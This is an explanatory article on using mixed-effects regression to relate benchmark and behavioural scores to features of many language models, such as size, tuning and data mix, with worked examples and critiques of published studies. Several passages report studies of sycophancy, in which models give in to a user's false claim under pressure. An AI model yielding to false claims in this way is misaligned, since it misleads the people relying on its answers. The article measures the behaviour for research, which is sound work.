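# Regressing benchmark and behavioural scores on model features across many language models

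## What does a regression across language models try to explain?

A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Hundreds are public, and they differ in size, training data, internal design and what their developers did after the first round of training. To learn which of these differences matter, researchers test dozens of models on the same questions and then run a regression, a statistical procedure that estimates how much a score rises or falls, on average, with each recorded feature. The scores may come from a benchmark, which is a fixed test of ability such as a set of mathematics problems, or from a test of behaviour, such as how readily a model agrees with a user who is wrong. The usual tool is mixed-effects regression, which estimates average effects and also how much groups of scores differ from one another.

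Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether larger models are less sycophantic, meaning less likely to give in to a user's false claim. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) summarises the earlier findings. Çelebi and colleagues tested 22 models and found that larger models within a family resisted better. Anagnostidis and Bulian found the larger Llama 2 chat models easier to influence, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation with size. The set-ups differed too much to compare these results directly.

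De Marez and colleagues ran the same test on 56 models, ranging in size from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model chose between a true and a false answer to a factual question, first under a neutral prompt and then with an added message, such as an expert's endorsement of the false answer. A model counted as giving in if it chose the true answer under the neutral prompt and the false one after the message was added.

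### The data table and its layers

The data for such a study form a long table with one row per model and item. An item is one test question or prompt, normally the same for every model. Here are six rows from an invented example:

| Model | Family | Parameters (billions) | Item | Pressure in the item | Gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 1 | 1 | unsure user | 0 |
| A | P | 1 | 2 | expert | 1 |
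| B | Q | 1 | 1 | unsure user | 0 |
| B | Q | 1 | 2 | expert | 0 |
| C | P | 10 | 1 | unsure user | 0 |
| C | P | 10 | 2 | expert | 1 |

The rows of data are nested, and the lowest level is a single response. Models usually answer with some randomness, so researchers often give a model the same prompt several times. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. He asked about both options of each decision in nine phrasings and sent each prompt four times, which gives up to 1,440 replies per model about the same 20 decisions.

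Items and models are crossed, meaning that every model answers every item. A hard question lowers every model's score, and a weak model does badly on all questions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of sycophancy in medical conversations, allows for both effects by giving each question and each model its own baseline (a random intercept). The crossing is often incomplete. De Marez and colleagues kept a question for a given model only if that model knew the answer without pressure, so the set of items differs from model to model.

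Models and families, by contrast, are nested, since each model belongs to one family. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, define a family as a collection of models from one provider that typically share some features, such as the method of pretraining (the first and longest round of training, on huge amounts of text), and differ in others, such as size. Qwen 2.5 is an example. Because models in the same family share these features, they are not independent pieces of evidence.

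Each predictor in the regression varies at one of these layers. The kind of pressure varies from item to item, so an unsure user can be compared with an expert within each model. The user's role and the evidence the user offers, which *Why LLMs Give In* takes as predictors, also vary by item. Parameter count varies only between models, so it is the same in every row for a given model. Other features hardly vary even between models of one family. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of mathematical ability across languages, uses a grid of model families and sizes because the architecture, the data mix and the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into pieces) then stay fixed within a family. In such a sample, the data mix takes about as many values as there are families.

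This affects how much we can learn from a large table. The De Marez study has 147,000 observations, but only 56 models have a recorded size. One of its analyses compares models before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions), using 28,704 paired observations from 87 questions and 23 pairs of models. More questions would give a more precise estimate of how often each model gives in, but the number of models would still limit what we can learn about size.

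A regression can also ask whether a model feature matters more for some items than for others. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests what models infer about unfamiliar things from connecting words, and writes its regression on size like this:

accuracy ~ params × sense + (1 | family) + (1 | prompt_template)

Accuracy, on the left, is the outcome to explain. "Params" is the parameter count, and "sense" is the kind of connection the word expresses, which varies between items. The multiplication sign lets the effect of size differ between senses. The two terms in brackets give each family and each prompt wording its own baseline.

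### How researchers code the features

Before any of this can run, each model feature has to become a number or a category.

| Feature | Usual coding | For closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Size | logarithm of parameter count, sometimes plain billions | mostly undisclosed |
| Training tokens (pieces of text seen in training) | logarithm of the count | mostly undisclosed |
| Data mix | percentage of web text, code, books and so on | mostly undisclosed |
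| Architecture | categories, or counts such as number of layers | mostly undisclosed |
| Instruction tuning | 0 or 1, or one category per training stage | details undisclosed |
| Reasoning training | 0 or 1, or a third category beside base and tuned | usually announced, method undisclosed |
| Release date | months, or order within the family | public |
| Open or closed weights | 0 or 1 | public |

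Even model size can be entered in different ways. *WUGNECTIVES* uses billions of parameters, so the step from 1 to 2 billion counts as much as the step from 31 to 32 billion. Trott and colleagues take the logarithm, so the step from 1 to 10 billion counts as much as the step from 10 to 100 billion. Most studies also do this because the sizes in a sample often span a factor of a hundred. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so they have both a total and an active parameter count. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found that the total count predicted factual knowledge better, accounting for 67% of the variation between such models, compared with 41% for the active count.

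Regressions usually represent instruction tuning as a single column, with 0 for a base model, which has had only pretraining, and 1 for an instruction-tuned model. This column doesn't distinguish between the stages of tuning, which commonly starts with training on example answers and continues with training on judgements of which answer is better. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures sycophancy after each available stage, in 13 saved model versions from 5 lineages. Few developers publish models from the intermediate stages. Of the six families in De Marez and colleagues' sample, only OLMo 2 had them at matched sizes, so their main comparison is between base and tuned models.

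Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, adds another category. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) sorts its models into three regimes (base, chain-of-thought and reasoning). *WUGNECTIVES* compares base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of one 14-billion-parameter model using sum coding, where each coefficient gives a category's distance from the average of all three. With 0/1 coding, it would give the distance from the category coded 0, so readers need to know the coding to interpret a coefficient.

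The training data mix is the hardest feature to obtain. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) searched the papers and configuration files of 92 pretrained models for the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing, but many of the shares were missing. As a substitute, they generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model with an empty prompt and used a classifier to sort them by type. For models with a recorded share of web text, the estimated and true shares had a correlation of 0.92.

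For closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, the gaps are much wider. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) lists a size for all 29 of its models, though 10 have a question mark under training tokens. But that same year Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on openness, found that two of ten developers disclosed model size. The later edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on data, computing power and other inputs to training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each satisfied at most three. Open weights help only partly, because anyone can count the parameters in a downloaded model but the download does not include the training data. Wan and colleagues rate DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba as relatively opaque, although all three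 release weights.

Some researchers estimate the missing values. Li infers a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows, after calibrating on 93 open models, and the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. When a developer reports no details, the research group Epoch AI estimates training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training) from benchmark performance. These estimates are good enough for a rough ranking, but using them to predict benchmark scores is circular because they are themselves derived from scores. Most studies that use size as a predictor therefore include only open-weight models, and their results describe those models. Parikh included closed models and used release order within each family instead of size. Newer models are usually also more capable, so he cannot separate the effect of release order from that of capability.

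### Reading a coefficient, with six models

Suppose the invented models A to F have each answered the same 100 items, and the researcher has averaged each model's results into a single rate of giving in.

| Model | Family | Parameters (billions) | Logarithm (base 10) | Gave in (%) | Regression's prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P | 1 | 0 | 53 | 45 | +8 |
| B | Q | 1 | 0 | 38 | 45 | −7 |
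| C | P | 10 | 1 | 39 | 35 | +4 |
| D | Q | 10 | 1 | 29 | 35 | −6 |
| E | P | 100 | 2 | 28 | 25 | +3 |
| F | Q | 100 | 2 | 23 | 25 | −2 |

The regression finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared distances to the six points. Here the line is rate = 45 − 10 × log(size). The **regression coefficient** is −10, so each tenfold increase in size goes with a rate 10 percentage points lower. The **residual** is the difference between a model's actual rate and the rate the line predicts. Model A's residual is +8, because it gave in 8 percentage points more often than its size would suggest.

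A different set of six models would have given a somewhat different line. The **standard error** estimates how far the coefficient would typically move from one such sample to the next. It grows with the residuals and shrinks when the sample has more models or a wider range of sizes. In the example, the squared residuals add up to 178. Dividing by 4 (six models minus the two numbers that define the line) and taking the square root gives a typical miss of 6.7 points. The standard error is this miss divided by the square root of the summed squared distances of the log sizes from their mean. That square root is 2 here, so the standard error is 3.3.

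A 95% **confidence interval** extends a set number of standard errors to either side of the estimated coefficient, about 2.8 with so few models and close to 2 with many. If researchers repeated the study many times with new models, 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true coefficient. Here the interval runs from −19.3 to −0.7, so the data are consistent with both a large benefit of size and a trivial one.

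The **p-value**, here 0.04, is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one observed if size had no relation to giving in. It is easy to misread as a 4% chance that size makes no difference, a probability that this calculation does not give.

All of these figures assume that the residuals are unrelated. In the table they are related, since every model in family P lies above the line and every model in family Q lies below it. Mixed-effects regression is designed to handle such patterns.

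A published result can be read the same way. Trott and colleagues gave 41 open models short stories in which one character moves an object, sometimes without another character seeing, and checked where the model expected the other character to look for it. They regressed each model's accuracy on the logarithm of size, the logarithm of training tokens and a 0/1 column for instruction tuning. The coefficient for size was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.02 and p below .001. A model ten times larger, with the same number of training tokens and the same tuning status, scored about 8 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 12 points. Neither of the other two coefficients was statistically significant. The residuals were sizeable here too. The most accurate model had 13 billion parameters, while the largest had 32 billion.

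### Why released models, and how this differs from a scaling law

The cleanest way to measure the effect of model size is to train models and change one thing at a time, but most researchers can't train enough models to cover the combinations. Four sizes, three data mixes and two amounts of data require 24 pretraining runs, before any instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues describe studies that vary a single factor as rigorous but say they take a lot of compute and development time. Such studies also tend to cover only one decision each. Testing existing models is much cheaper, and Parikh puts the cost of his test at about a dollar per model. But developers chose each model's combination of features for their own reasons, so the effects of features that vary together are hard to separate.

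Scaling laws come from the training-it-yourself side. A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as training grows, fitted while architecture and data stay the same. A common form is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text), N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters constants to estimate. The fit can be very tight, and it holds for that recipe. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write the law for a single family in terms of training compute:

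$$\log(E_m) \approx \beta_f \log(C_m) + \alpha_f$$

with E for the error of model m in predicting text and C for its training compute. For benchmark errors, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the logarithm of E/(1 − E) takes the place of log(E). The small f is the important part. Every family has its own slope and its own starting level, and researchers often have only three to five models of a family from which to estimate both.

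A regression across many models pools the model families to estimate an average slope, and the mixed-effects version also estimates how much the families vary around it. Ruan and colleagues also pool families, but to predict performance on harder tasks. They extract a few general capabilities from the benchmark scores of 77 base models in 21 families and use these as predictors in place of compute. The first capability accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. Under this approach, families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The method works well for forecasting and can include models whose developers disclose nothing, because the predictors are scores, but it does not identify which model features produced the capability.

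The coefficient for size in a scaling law therefore describes the effect of running one developer's recipe at a larger scale. In a regression across released models, it describes how larger models differ from smaller ones after adjusting for the recorded features, so it also includes the effects of any unrecorded changes that developers tend to make along with size. A grid of model families and sizes, like the one in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, falls between the two because it compares sizes within each family but covers several recipes.

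## How does a mixed-effects regression work on such data?

A mixed-effects regression gives items, models and families terms of their own, so it can handle patterns such as the gap between families P and Q in the invented example. Take a model m from family f that answers item i, and let x be the logarithm of the model's size. The equation is

$$y_{mi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_m + v_i + u_m + a_f + b_f x_m + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

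| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β₀ + β₁x | average effects: the line for a typical family |
| v | item intercept: how far this item's scores lie above or below those of a typical item |
| u | model intercept: how far this model lies from what its size and family predict |
| a | family intercept: how far the family's whole line lies above or below the average line |
| b | family slope: how much steeper or flatter the family's line is than the average line |
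| ε | noise in a single response |

A study with more features has more β terms. The regression treats the βs as fixed unknown numbers and v, u, a and b as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero. It estimates the variance of each distribution, which describes how widely the draws spread. A thousand items therefore add one unknown instead of a thousand.

In the six-model example, a line fitted to family P alone is 52.5 − 12.5x, and one fitted to family Q alone is 37.5 − 7.5x. Their average is the earlier line, 45 − 10x, so family P has an intercept deviation of +7.5 and a slope deviation of −2.5. Model E has 100 billion parameters, so x is 2. The average line gives 45 − 20 = 25, and family P's terms add 7.5 − 5 = 2.5, for a total of 27.5. Model E gave in 28% of the time. The remaining 0.5 is the model's own deviation, mixed with any noise left after averaging 100 responses.

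The family terms also change the standard error of the size coefficient, and they can move it in either direction:

| Family terms in the regression | Standard error of the size coefficient |
|---|---|
| none | 3.3 |
| intercept | 1.5 |
| intercept and slope | 2.5 |

The family intercept lowers it because the constant gap between P and Q no longer counts as scatter. The family slope raises it again because the estimated effect of size differs between the two families (−12.5 against −7.5), and only two families are being averaged. If every family had the same true slope, 1.5 would be the right figure. For a claim about families outside the sample, 2.5 is better, though an estimate of variation based on two families is very rough.

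When each answer is simply right or wrong, a straight line can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1. Researchers then usually switch to a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{mi}}{1-\pi_{mi}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_m + v_i + u_m + a_f + b_f x_m$$

Here π is the probability that model m answers item i correctly, and the left side is its log-odds, or logit. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, and 73% has a logit of 1. The noise term disappears because the randomness is now in whether an answer with a 73% chance of being correct turns out to be correct. A logistic coefficient is in logits, and its size in percentage points depends on the model's starting probability.

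### Crossed and nested groups

Since items and models are crossed, each needs its own term. Since models are nested in families, a model's total deviation is the sum of a family part and a part of its own. In the notation of lme4, the R package that most researchers use for these regressions, the groups in the equation above look like this:

(1 | item) + (1 + x | family) + (1 | family:model)

The 1 stands for an intercept, and the x before the bar adds a slope for size. These terms specify which responses are likely to resemble each other.

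| Two responses from | Deviations in common |
|---|---|
| the same model, different items | model, family |
| two models of one family, same item | family, item |
| two models of one family, different items | family |
| models of different families, same item | item |
| models of different families, different items | none |

If the regression leaves out a term, it treats the responses in that row as less related than they are. The family term simplifies by treating all members of a family as equally related and different families as unrelated. A covariance built from a family tree can relax these assumptions.

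### Estimating the variances

The standard way to fit such an equation is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed data most probable. It tends to underestimate variances, because the fitted line is the one closest to the observed points, and the points therefore lie closer to it than to the true line. In the six-model example, maximum likelihood would divide the summed squared residuals by 6 and get a variance of 29.7, while the earlier calculation divided by 4 and got 44.5. **Restricted maximum likelihood** (REML) makes the same kind of correction in a mixed-effects regression. It estimates the variances from the part of the data that does not depend on the average effects, then uses those variances to estimate the average effects. The correction matters most when a study has many features and few models.

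REML can't make up for a lack of groups. The lecture notes *Mixed and Hierarchical Models* simulate a survey of 1,000 people in 26 counties, where incomes vary about as much between counties as within them. The 95% interval for the standard deviation is 1.91 to 2.09 within counties, but 1.50 to 2.63 between them, because the between-county estimate rests on only 26 counties. In a study of language models, the groups are the models and families. The usual standard errors also treat the estimated variances as exact, so small samples need further corrections.

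Once it has the variances, the software can estimate each group's own deviation. It does not take the raw deviation at face value. Suppose a model gives in 8 points more often than its size and family predict. Some of that is probably luck, so the estimate moves towards zero, which statisticians call **shrinkage**. The raw deviation is multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}$$

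The numerator is the between-model variance, which measures how much the true scores of models with the same recorded features differ. The second term in the denominator is the noise variance of one model's mean over n items. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points for true scores and 45 points for single responses, which is about right for yes-or-no answers.

| Items per model | Weight | Estimate for a raw deviation of 8 points |
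|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 7.4 |

Shrinkage is useful when models have answered different numbers of items, as in the study by De Marez and colleagues, who dropped the questions that each model lacked the knowledge to answer. A model with few remaining questions can easily have an extreme estimate by chance, and shrinkage moves that estimate further toward the average than it moves the others. Likewise, the slope of a model family with two sizes moves further toward the average than that of a family with eight.

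### INCLUDE-2.0: does size close the language gap?

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, collected more than 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages and had each one translated into English. Most open models did better on the English versions. The researchers wanted to know whether this gap narrows as models grow. They used only questions whose answer is the same everywhere, such as those on mathematics or physics, so that a wrong answer would be less likely to reflect missing local knowledge. Their regression is

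correct ~ logP * c + (1 + logP | family) + (1 | language) + (1 | item)

where logP is the logarithm of the parameter count, centred on its average, and c is 0 for the English version and 1 for the original. The star puts in both variables and their interaction. Each family has its own intercept and its own size slope, and each language and item has an intercept. The sample for this analysis was 22 models from six families: eight from Qwen, six from Gemma, and two each from Apertus, Aya Expanse, Llama and Mistral.

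The researchers fitted a second version without the item intercept. The brackets give credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Coefficient (logits) | With item intercept | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.430 [0.138, 0.727] | 0.336 [0.062, 0.619] |
| Original language instead of English | −0.371 [−0.616, −0.141] | −0.285 [−0.515, −0.064] |
| Size × original language | 0.079 [−0.214, 0.447] | 0.058 [−0.272, 0.383] |

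Because the regression includes an interaction, the first coefficient is the effect of size on the English questions, and the second is the language gap for a model of average size. Both intervals exclude zero, so larger models did better in English, and models of average size did worse in the original language than in English. The third coefficient measures how the gap changes with size, and a positive value would mean that larger models have a smaller gap. Romanou and colleagues conclude that they have no reliable evidence of narrowing.

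That is a fair reading, but the interval is too wide to show that the gap stays constant. At the interval's upper end, a one-unit increase in log size would more than close a gap of 0.371, and at its lower end it would widen the gap by more than half.

All three coefficients are about 1.3 times larger with the item intercept than without it, which is a peculiarity of logistic regression. The version with the intercept describes how the odds change on a given question. Without it, the regression describes the odds over a mixture of easy and hard questions, many of which are so easy or so hard that a somewhat better model gets the same result. Two studies can therefore report different logistic coefficients for the same data because only one includes item intercepts.

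The estimated size slopes range from 0.08 for Apertus to 0.57 for Gemma. The raw scores show the same contrast. On these questions in the original language, Apertus rose from 39.7% to 41.4% between 8 and 70 billion parameters, while Gemma 3 rose from 49.6% to 65.2% between 4 and 27 billion. The six slopes average 0.33, close to the size coefficient in the version without item intercepts, so they probably come from that version. With only two sizes, a family's slope is the difference between two models, so anything unusual about either model affects the slope.

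### What happens without an intercept per model

The formula in *INCLUDE-2.0* has no separate intercept for each model. Omitting it means assuming that the scores of two models of the same family and size would differ only because of noise in single answers. Under that assumption, every additional question is new evidence about the effect of size.

In practice, models also differ because of their data, their tuning and many unrecorded choices. Those differences don't average out over questions, since each model carries its own through the whole test. For a simple regression on size with n items per model, the standard error of the size coefficient is roughly

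$$\text{with the intercept: } \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_u^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}}{S} \qquad\qquad \text{without it: } \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_\varepsilon^2/n}}{S}$$

where S is the same measure of spread in the log sizes that came to 2 in the six-model example. Suppose that 20 models have an S of 3, with the same standard deviations as before (5 points between models and 45 between responses).

| Items per model | Standard error with model intercept | Without |
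|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 0.15 |

With a random intercept for each model, testing ten times as many items makes the estimated effect of model size almost no more precise, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from variation between the 20 models. If the regression omits that intercept, the standard error keeps falling as the number of items grows, and a 2-point effect that could easily be due to chance looks highly significant.

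The family slopes in *INCLUDE-2.0* partly make up for the missing model intercept. In the four families with two models each, a family intercept and slope can absorb almost everything particular to those two models. The missing intercept matters more for Gemma and Qwen, which have more models. The Gemma group includes a 7-billion-parameter model from an earlier generation than the Gemma 3 models, and the formula has no term for generation. The published coefficients aren't enough to work out how much wider the interval for size would be with a model intercept.

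A regression on one average score per model, like the one by Trott and colleagues, avoids this error because its residual already includes each model's own deviation.

*WUGNECTIVES*, a study of what models infer from connecting words, used a different set of random intercepts for each of its three questions. The three formulas otherwise have the same form.

| Feature tested | Random intercepts | Reported coefficient | p |
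|---|---|---|---|
| Size, per billion parameters | family, prompt wording | 0.008 | .10 |
| Instruction tuning | model, prompt wording | −0.004 | .826 |
| Reasoning training | prompt wording | 0.06 over base, 0.08 over instruction-tuned | < .001 |

The formula in the appendix for the size test again has a random intercept for family but none for model, though the main text mentions a random effect for model instead. If the formula is right, the standard error is probably too small. The paper's conclusion still holds, because it found no clear effect of size and a larger standard error would normally make the result even less significant. The missing term would have been a serious problem if the p-value had been .01.

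For instruction tuning, the formula does have an intercept for "model", but "model" could mean either a single version or a base model together with its tuned version. If each of the 16 versions has its own intercept, the regression compares the eight base models with the eight tuned ones without matching each tuned model to its base. If a base model and its tuned version share an intercept, the regression compares them within pairs. The paired comparison is more precise, but it also requires a random slope for tuning, because tuning may help one model and harm another.

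The reasoning test has the smallest p-value but the narrowest basis, with only one model version per category, so the regression can't include a model intercept. The result is good evidence that this reasoning version did better than its two relatives across the prompts. It can't show how much reasoning training would help another model, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

### What happens without an intercept per item

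Leaving out the item intercept usually makes the standard error of a difference between models larger. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. With a random intercept for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding an intercept for each question reduced it to 0.0130. A paired comparison on each question gave about 0.0128.

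The estimated variances explain the drop. In the first version, the variance left over as noise was 0.1834. In the second, differences between questions accounted for 0.0572 of the variance, and the noise fell to 0.1265. The standard error of a difference between two means is the square root of twice the noise variance divided by the number of questions, which gives 0.0157 for the first version and 0.0130 for the second. A regression that doesn't group answers by question counts differences in difficulty as noise, even though all six models answered the same questions and difficulty therefore cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

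When models have answered different items, the item intercept also corrects for any difference in difficulty between their sets.

Mandujano Reyes gave each of the six models its own fixed coefficient, because the aim was to compare those particular models. The standard error of 0.0130 therefore describes how much the difference might change with new questions. A claim about a model feature needs to hold for new models too, so the analysis must also account for between-model variance.

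### Random or separately estimated interactions

A researcher could also give every group its own constant, as in an ordinary regression, and skip the normal distributions. This becomes difficult when combinations of groups need constants too. Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, studied why models do worse in some languages than in others. Their data covered seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, according to the appendix (the main text says 63). A model may be unusually good at one language or one benchmark, and a benchmark may be unusually hard in one language. The models and languages alone make 378 combinations, and many benchmark-language pairs have very few scores.

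Separate constants for all of these would mostly fit noise. Uppadhyay and colleagues treated them as random effects, so that each kind of interaction has one variance and the estimates for poorly measured combinations shrink towards zero. They left out the three-way interaction of model, benchmark and language because, with one score per combination, it could not be distinguished from noise.

On tests of knowledge and understanding, differences between models accounted for 66.7% of the variance in scores, and the interaction of model and benchmark for only 13.6%. On reasoning tests, the interaction accounted for 46.3% and differences between models for 12.7%. A model that was good at one reasoning benchmark was often not good at another, which makes an average over reasoning benchmarks hard to interpret.

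They also gave each model a random slope for the number of tokens its tokenizer needs per word. On average, this number had no clear effect on reasoning scores, but the slopes accounted for 12.1% of the variance, which suggests that splitting words into many pieces hurts some models much more than others. This finding is tentative because there were only seven models, and the researchers say the individual slopes are heavily shrunken.

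### How many random slopes?

Psycholinguists have argued about random slopes in studies of people for more than a decade. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, advise researchers who test a hypothesis to include every random effect that the design justifies. Under this advice, a study of whether an expert's endorsement makes language models give in more often should let the effect of the endorsement vary from model to model. Otherwise, when there are thousands of responses, a strong effect in a few models can be mistaken for a general one.

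Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) replied in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that small data sets can't support so many terms. They reanalysed an experiment with 56 people and 32 items, for which the full set of random effects has 72 variances and correlations. The software produced estimates after 39,004 steps, but many were redundant. They then removed terms step by step until three variances remained: the intercepts for people and items, and one slope for items. The conclusions about the average effects stayed the same throughout.

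In other cases, unnecessary slopes can make a real effect harder to detect. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, found that each added layer of complexity did this in simulations with 50 people and 20 items when the true slopes did not vary. They accept that a regression with only intercepts can produce too many false positives when slopes do vary. As a compromise, they suggest keeping the slopes that the data support.

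Deciding what the data support is difficult. Software often warns that it has failed to converge, or find a stable solution, and many researchers take this as a sign that the regression has too many terms. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) tested this by simulating data with a known, full set of random effects and fitting a regression with the same set. Some fits still failed to converge, so those failures were not evidence that the slopes were absent. Bayesian software usually gives an answer where other software fails, which is partly why Uppadhyay and colleagues chose it. With few groups, though, that answer depends heavily on the prior assumptions.

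Both sides of this dispute apply to studies of language models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, size and language version both vary within every family, language and item, so the design would allow slopes for both, and for their interaction, in all three groupings. With the intercept, each grouping would have four random effects, described by a total of ten variances and correlations. An intercept and a language-version slope for each model would add three more, for a total of 33, where the published formula has five. Six families, four of them with two models, are too few to estimate the ten parameters for family.

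It is sensible to start with the random terms that bear on the coefficient in question. For the interaction in *INCLUDE-2.0*, that is the language-version slope for each model. Each model has, in effect, one language gap, so the test of whether the gap narrows with size rests on 22 gaps. This slope is easy to overlook because an earlier guideline asked for a random slope for an interaction only when both of its variables vary within the group, and size does not vary within a model. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, calls that guideline technically correct but inadequate.

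The model intercept is the first term to include when estimating the effect of size itself, and the dispute gives no reason to leave it out. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand unfamiliar accents, says in explaining its own choices that including all possible random intercepts is not controversial.

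## Which model features predict benchmark scores?

Model size is the most consistent predictor of benchmark scores, and it still predicts them among recent models. *JFinBench* (2026), a test built from Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between total parameter count and score across nine open-weight models. Models of equal size can still score differently. Kimi K3's developer trained it further to produce Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 3.5 points higher with the same 2.8 trillion parameters. Predictions based partly on size are sometimes far off. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, a regression on size and language features predicted that Apertus 70B would score 75% on mathematics questions in English, but the model scored 23%.

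The size effect can also depend on a few uncertain data points. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, found a correlation of 0.56 between model size and answer quality across 17 models (p = 0.02), but the sizes of three proprietary models were estimates. Among the 14 models with public sizes, no such correlation was significant.

Size matters more on some benchmarks than on others. For each benchmark, Liu and colleagues fitted a scaling law that predicts scores from model size and training tokens. It accounted for 85% of the variation in scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) but only 29% on TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). They then asked how much of the remaining variation other model features could predict.

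### How much do the other features add?

The study covers 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. It excludes fine-tuned and mixture-of-experts models. The candidate features include the shares of code, web text and other sources in the training data, architectural details, and properties of the models' generated text, such as how often it uses question words.

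They used boosted decision trees instead of a mixed-effects regression. A decision tree sorts the models with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than 3 billion parameters or more than 20% code in its data, and predicts one value for each group. The software builds 50 or 100 small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This method can find thresholds and combinations of features without a formula chosen in advance. However, it gives no coefficients with standard errors, has no random effects for model families, and can't extrapolate beyond the sizes in the sample.

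Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with three-fold cross-validation. They divided the models into three parts, fitted the trees on two and predicted the scores in the third, repeating this until each part had been the test set. The table gives the average gap between predicted and actual scores, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Guessing the median score | Simple formula, size and tokens | Trees, size and tokens | Trees, with extra features |
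|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.60 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 11.79 | 8.61 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| GSM8K | 15.65 | 11.03 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge, five examples given) | 12.25 | 8.39 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| TruthfulQA | 3.72 | 3.40 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

Adding the extra features to trees that used only size and tokens reduced the error by about 28% on Lambada and 3% on MathQA, with the other benchmarks in between. On the benchmarks scored by accuracy, the error fell by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points. On GSM8K, replacing the formula with trees that used the same two features cut the error by 5 points, while adding the extra features cut it by only another 0.9 points.

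The gain is probably somewhat overstated because of how the researchers chose the features. They started with size and tokens and repeatedly added whichever feature lowered the error most. With about 50 candidates and 92 models, some features will lower the error by luck, and the paper doesn't describe using a separate set of models for this step. The features selected for TruthfulQA include how far words typically are from the grammatical root of their sentence in a model's generated text, which has no obvious connection to truthfulness.

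### Would the gain hold for new models?

The p-values for these gains are tiny, for example 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, which control chance elements such as the division into three parts. For each seed, they measured the error with and without the extra features, then compared the 50 pairs of errors with a paired t-test.

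The result of such a test depends on the number of seeds. Suppose the extra features lower the error by 0.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds. With 50 seeds, the test statistic is 0.7 / (0.4/√50) = 12.4. With 200 seeds it would be about 25 and the p-value would be far smaller, although the data would be the same 92 models. The published p-values therefore show that the gain does not come from one lucky split. Testing whether it would hold for new models would require treating models or families as the observations, instead of seeds.

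A related problem is that random folds can put models from the same family in both the training and the test set. The sample has 17 Pythia models and 11 CodeGen models. The Pythia models include eight pairs of the same size that differ in whether the developer removed duplicate texts from the training data. The paper doesn't mention grouping the folds by family. With three random folds, when a Pythia model is in the test set, on average about 11 of the other 16 are in the training set. If the model belongs to a pair, the other member is in the training set about two-thirds of the time.

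The trees can then predict a model's score largely from the scores of other models in its family, so the errors in the table apply to new models that come mostly from families in the training data. The errors would probably be larger for a model from a new family. It is less clear how the gain from the extra features would change. Architecture and data mix help to identify a family, which would exaggerate their value, but both versions of the trees also use token counts, which often identify a family too.

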